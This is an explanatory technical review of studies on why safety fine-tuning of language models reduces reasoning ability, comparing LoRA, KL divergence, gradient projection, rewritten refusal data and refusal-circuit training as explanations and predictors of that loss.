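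A longer move in weight space can cause less capability loss than a shorter one. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and harmless requests activate only the first while harmful requests activate only the second. Changing the two weights by (0, 3) moves them 3 units and leaves the output for harmless requests unchanged. Changing them by (1, 1) moves them about 1.4 units but alters the output for both kinds of request.

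Mou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their models' internal signals. They gave each model 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts and measured how far the signals at the last token of the prompt had shifted from the original model's. LoRA shifted them less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts.

### Does LoRA avoid the directions that matter?

Mou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the direction of the update. They calculate the overlap between an update and the original weights in four steps:

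1. Find the input directions to which the original weight matrix responds most strongly, and keep the top eight.
2. Do the same for the update.
3. Compute the cosine between every pair of directions, one from each set. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.
4. Take the largest of the 64 cosines as the overlap.

In the matrices with the highest overlap, the value was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA puts safety into a nearly separate subspace, where it can't interfere with existing abilities.

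The low LoRA values are less remarkable than they seem, because they are not far above what random directions would give. Many of Llama's matrices take 4,096 inputs, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The largest of several thousand such cosines would be about 0.06. It is more surprising that full fine-tuning reuses the main directions of the original weights so strongly. Eight directions are also a tiny part of what a matrix does, so an update that avoids them can still interfere with the rest.

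Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a broader measure, the share of the whole update that lies along the 16 strongest directions of the original weights. LoRA updates overlapped with these directions less than full fine-tuning updates did in most parts of the model, but sometimes only slightly less. Removing the overlap after training lowered safety, so they enlarged the rest of the update by up to 25% to compensate. The resulting models did better on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on another. If the overlap caused most of the damage, removing it should have helped more consistently.

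The two studies also disagree about where LoRA works. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute its failure on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to the simplicity of instruction following, but Mou and colleagues used it successfully on chat models with seven and eight billion weights. Model size may be the better explanation. The experiments support the general claim that the direction of movement matters, but neither paper has found a measure of direction that reliably tracks the loss.

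### Changes in the model's outputs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. They settled on the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

E_x [ Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ) ].

The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer y the same probability, and it grows as the fine-tuned model makes the original model's usual answers less likely. Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each of them half the time. If the fine-tuned model gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%, the divergence is 0.51, although the model is just as accurate.

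The paper's main experiment took a small image network that had learned to tell odd from even digits and to recognise clothes, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers were correct. The experiment produced about 500 models per training method. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of weight change explained much less (R² between 0.34 and 0.58), as did measures of change in the network's activations (0.52 and 0.55).

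Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence directly. They calculated which correct labels would minimize it and trained a network on them. This network forgot less than networks trained by any other method, including reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the task and the training method stayed the same and only the choice of correct labels changed.

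They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning preserved the older abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence again predicted the forgetting, but less closely, with an R² of 0.71. They tested the weight-based predictors only in the small image network, so the evidence that changes in outputs predict forgetting better than changes in weights doesn't come from language models.

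In an independent check, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, training methods and datasets. A linear fit therefore explains about 27% of the variation, and sometimes a model with a larger divergence forgot less. Each estimate used only 100 examples, and noise may have weakened the correlation. Even so, the relation is clearly looser than in the image network.

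None of Shenfeld and colleagues' new tasks involved safety. Safety training poses a particular difficulty because a model that learns to refuse must greatly change its outputs on harmful requests. If it refuses 5% of them before training and 99% after, the divergence on those requests is at least 4.2. Two equally safe models would share this minimum, so only divergence above it could usefully distinguish them.

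Mou and colleagues' measurements suggest that a model's shift on harmful requests may be a poor guide to its capability loss. Their LoRA models shifted more than the fully fine-tuned ones on jailbreaks, which were the new task, but lost less capability. The LoRA models also shifted less on harmless prompts, which matches their smaller loss. These measurements are of internal signals rather than outputs, so they don't refute the KL account. But a developer using KL divergence to watch for a safety tax should probably measure it on ordinary requests as well.

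### Safety data in the model's own words

Reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities because the model trains on answers it wrote itself. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues had a model answer science questions and then trained it only on its own correct answers. It retained its earlier abilities about as well as with full reinforcement learning, which also uses wrong answers. Training on answers the model hadn't written caused more forgetting, even when the training also included wrong answers.

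*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* applies a similar idea to refusals. The researchers have the target model restate each example's reasoning in its own words, then the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instruction instead of following it, they use the original text. They then fine-tune the model on the resulting data in the usual way.

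They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
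| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Training on the original DirectRefusal text lowered reasoning by 39 points, and rewriting the text recovered 30 of them. In the larger model, s1.1-32B, reasoning fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original text and to 60.1% with the rewritten text. But the rewritten text gave somewhat less protection against jailbreaks. After training on it, the larger model responded safely to 82.0% of them, compared with 91.6% after training on the original.

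The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar wording caused the loss. A model that restates DirectRefusal's one-line thought in its own words probably writes more, so the gain could come from longer reasoning or more varied text. Rewriting STAR-1, which already contained careful reasoning about each request, gained only 3.4 points. A better test would hold length constant and vary only who wrote the text.

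The researchers also report that reasoning accuracy falls as the mismatch grows. Accuracy was 56.6% with 100 DirectRefusal examples and 16.4% with 600. In a second experiment, they used 600 examples throughout and rewrote a growing share of them, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments tested 600 original examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. The paper does not explain this 12.6-point gap, so small differences within either experiment are weak evidence.

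Their measure of mismatch also falls under the outputs account, because it compares the model's answers to mathematics problems before and after safety training. A model that starts refusing those problems, or answering them in one line, will score low on both similarity and accuracy, so the two scores are bound to fall together. To test the data account, the researchers could have measured the probability that the target model assigned to the safety examples before any training. That number would be available early enough to forecast the loss.

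The weights may also have moved less on the rewritten data, because a model needs to change less to imitate text to which it already assigns high probability. The paper does not report how far the weights moved.

The researchers also trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten refusals with a form of LoRA. Safety reached 98.7%, and reasoning rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. The matching run on the original refusals left all three safety scores unchanged, so it apparently failed to train and is a poor comparison. The successful run still shows that this model could learn to refuse nearly every harmful request without any measurable loss of reasoning.

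### When a safety step harms reasoning

The direction account has an exact form for a single, very small training step. Let J(θ) be the model's reasoning performance, g_r the gradient of its reasoning loss (so that g_r = −∇J) and g_s the gradient of its safety loss. A safety step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_s. A first-order expansion gives

J(θ − ηg_s) = J(θ) + η⟨g_s, g_r⟩ + terms of order η².

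The safety step also improves reasoning when the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and harms it when the inner product is negative.

For example, suppose g_r is (1, 0). Safety gradients of (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, so they move the weights equally far. Their inner products with g_r are 3 and −3, so the first helps reasoning and the second harms it. For small steps, therefore, the distance moved cannot explain the loss.

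In SAVeR², Sun and colleagues use this condition to correct each safety step. If the inner product is negative, they remove the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning:

g̃_s = g_s − min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) · g_r / ‖g_r‖².

In the example, (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which is perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. The step is a fifth shorter but no longer harms reasoning to first order. The corrected gradient is the closest one to the original that meets this condition.

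The terms of order η² remain, because the reasoning gradient changes as the weights move. Sun and colleagues prove that after T steps the total safety tax is at most

(L/2) · Σ η_t² ‖g̃_s + βg_r‖²,

where L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change and β sets the weight of the reasoning problems that they train on alongside the safety data. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would keep the total movement about the same but halve this limit. The size of each step therefore still matters after the correction, even though its first-order harm has gone.

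The proof covers only the reasoning that g_r represents, and Sun and colleagues estimate g_r from a sample of problems. They choose problems that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the correction removes as little of that gradient as possible. The problems most at risk from safety training may therefore get the least protection.

The correction seems to have helped only partly. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the 7-billion-parameter model lost about two points on MATH-500 and seven on LiveCodeBench. The correction removed the loss in mathematics but recovered only about one of the seven points lost in programming. They also don't report how well the inner products during training predict the final loss, so the experiment tests whether the correction reduces the loss more than whether the inner products predict it.

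The image-network experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues connects this account to the one about outputs. At each training step, they compared the direction of the update with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing images. Updates that changed the outputs more on the new task also tended to point more in that harmful direction. KL divergence may therefore predict forgetting because it reflects how much harmful movement has accumulated.

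### Confining training to a refusal circuit

A developer could also try to choose in advance which weights to change. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for a *refusal circuit* in models before safety training. Their algorithm switches neurons off until the few that remain refuse harmful requests on their own and the rest of the network, run without those few, complies. The circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. The original models refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests, the circuits alone refused all of them, and the models without their circuits refused none.

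These results suggest that some capacity to refuse exists before safety training. The distribution-grounded paper supports this, since training s1.1-7B on ten refusals from DirectRefusal raised its rate of safe responses from 38% to 89%. However, a circuit that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100% on harmful ones. Yu and colleagues found several circuits in the same model, with an average overlap of 26%, so there is no single set of refusal neurons to protect or train.

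They then restricted LoRA updates to one circuit. For comparison, they trained ordinary LoRA, an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, and "safety neurons" selected by SN-Tune, an earlier method. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, after supervised fine-tuning on refusals.

| Part of the model trained | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 83.1 | 33.4 |
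| All (ordinary LoRA) | 45.8 | 80.5 | 30.6 |
| Refusal circuit | 48.9 | 83.2 | 32.7 |
| Random neurons | 49.1 | 84.1 | 31.0 |
| SN-Tune safety neurons | 31.5 | 70.4 | 28.8 |

Training only the circuit preserved more mathematical ability than ordinary LoRA, but training random neurons preserved about as much as training the circuit. The circuit's advantage over random neurons was clearer in safety. Averaged over four random seeds, harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time against the Llama model with only the circuit trained, and 20% of the time against the one with random neurons trained. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

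Yu and colleagues suggest that the alignment tax arises when safety updates also change weights that serve other abilities. The results from training random neurons don't fit that explanation well, because many of those neurons presumably serve other abilities, yet training them did little harm. Restricting the update to a few neurons doesn't guarantee protection either. The SN-Tune models lost the most mathematical ability, and the Llama version refused 86% of harmless requests that looked harmful.

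Circuit training may also cause less capability loss partly because the model learns less from it. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from XSTest, ordinary LoRA cut Llama's rate of harmful responses from 64.5% to 50.5%, while circuit training cut it only to 62.0%.

### Which measure best forecasts the loss?

KL divergence has the best record of any measured quantity, but nobody has shown that it predicts a safety tax. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated their R² values on the same runs they used to fit the curves. They repeated the image experiment with two different sets of labels and got the same relation between divergence and forgetting, which is a modest test on new runs. *Retaining by Doing* tested the relation on a separate collection of language models and found it much weaker. Neither study fitted a curve on some models and used it to predict the size of the loss in others.

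KL divergence also can't forecast capability loss before training, because computing it requires a fine-tuned model. It could still serve as a warning during training, because a developer can compute it at every checkpoint without running capability benchmarks.

The most promising early measures are the probability the target model assigns to the safety text and how strongly the safety and reasoning gradients initially conflict. Both can be computed before the weights change. The evidence for them comes from methods that reduce the capability loss, but such a method can work even if the measure it is based on predicts the loss poorly. For example, rewriting the safety text changes its length and variety as well as its probability, so the smaller loss may not come from the change in probability.

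The evidence is weakest for distance as a predictor of the loss. It predicted poorly in the image network, and in Mou and colleagues' models, greater distance often went with a smaller loss. A developer could therefore infer little about how much reasoning ability a model had lost from how far a safety run had moved its weights.

### What successful averaging can't settle

All four accounts predict that averaging the original and safety-trained weights will recover capability. Let Δ be the task vector. The averaged model lies α‖Δ‖ from the original weights, so its distance shrinks in proportion to α. Any harmful part of the movement shrinks by the same factor. For small changes, the KL divergence from the original model is about

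½α² · ΔᵀFΔ,

where F describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each weight. At α=0.8, the model has moved 80% as far and its divergence is about 64% as large. The quadratic curve for capability also leaves 64% of the loss at that point. The effects of badly matched safety data fade too, because the averaged model contains less of what it learned from them.

A recovery of 36% at α=0.8 would fit every account equally well, because the quantities the accounts disagree about all change together along the line between the two models. Even a detailed curve can't show which of them caused the loss. Comparisons between runs can separate them. For example, LoRA moved Llama's weights further than full fine-tuning did, but caused less damage.

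Interpolation changes how far the weights move but not the direction, which explains why distance can matter within one run and still fail to predict the capability loss in another. Moving less far in the direction set by a run usually means losing less capability.
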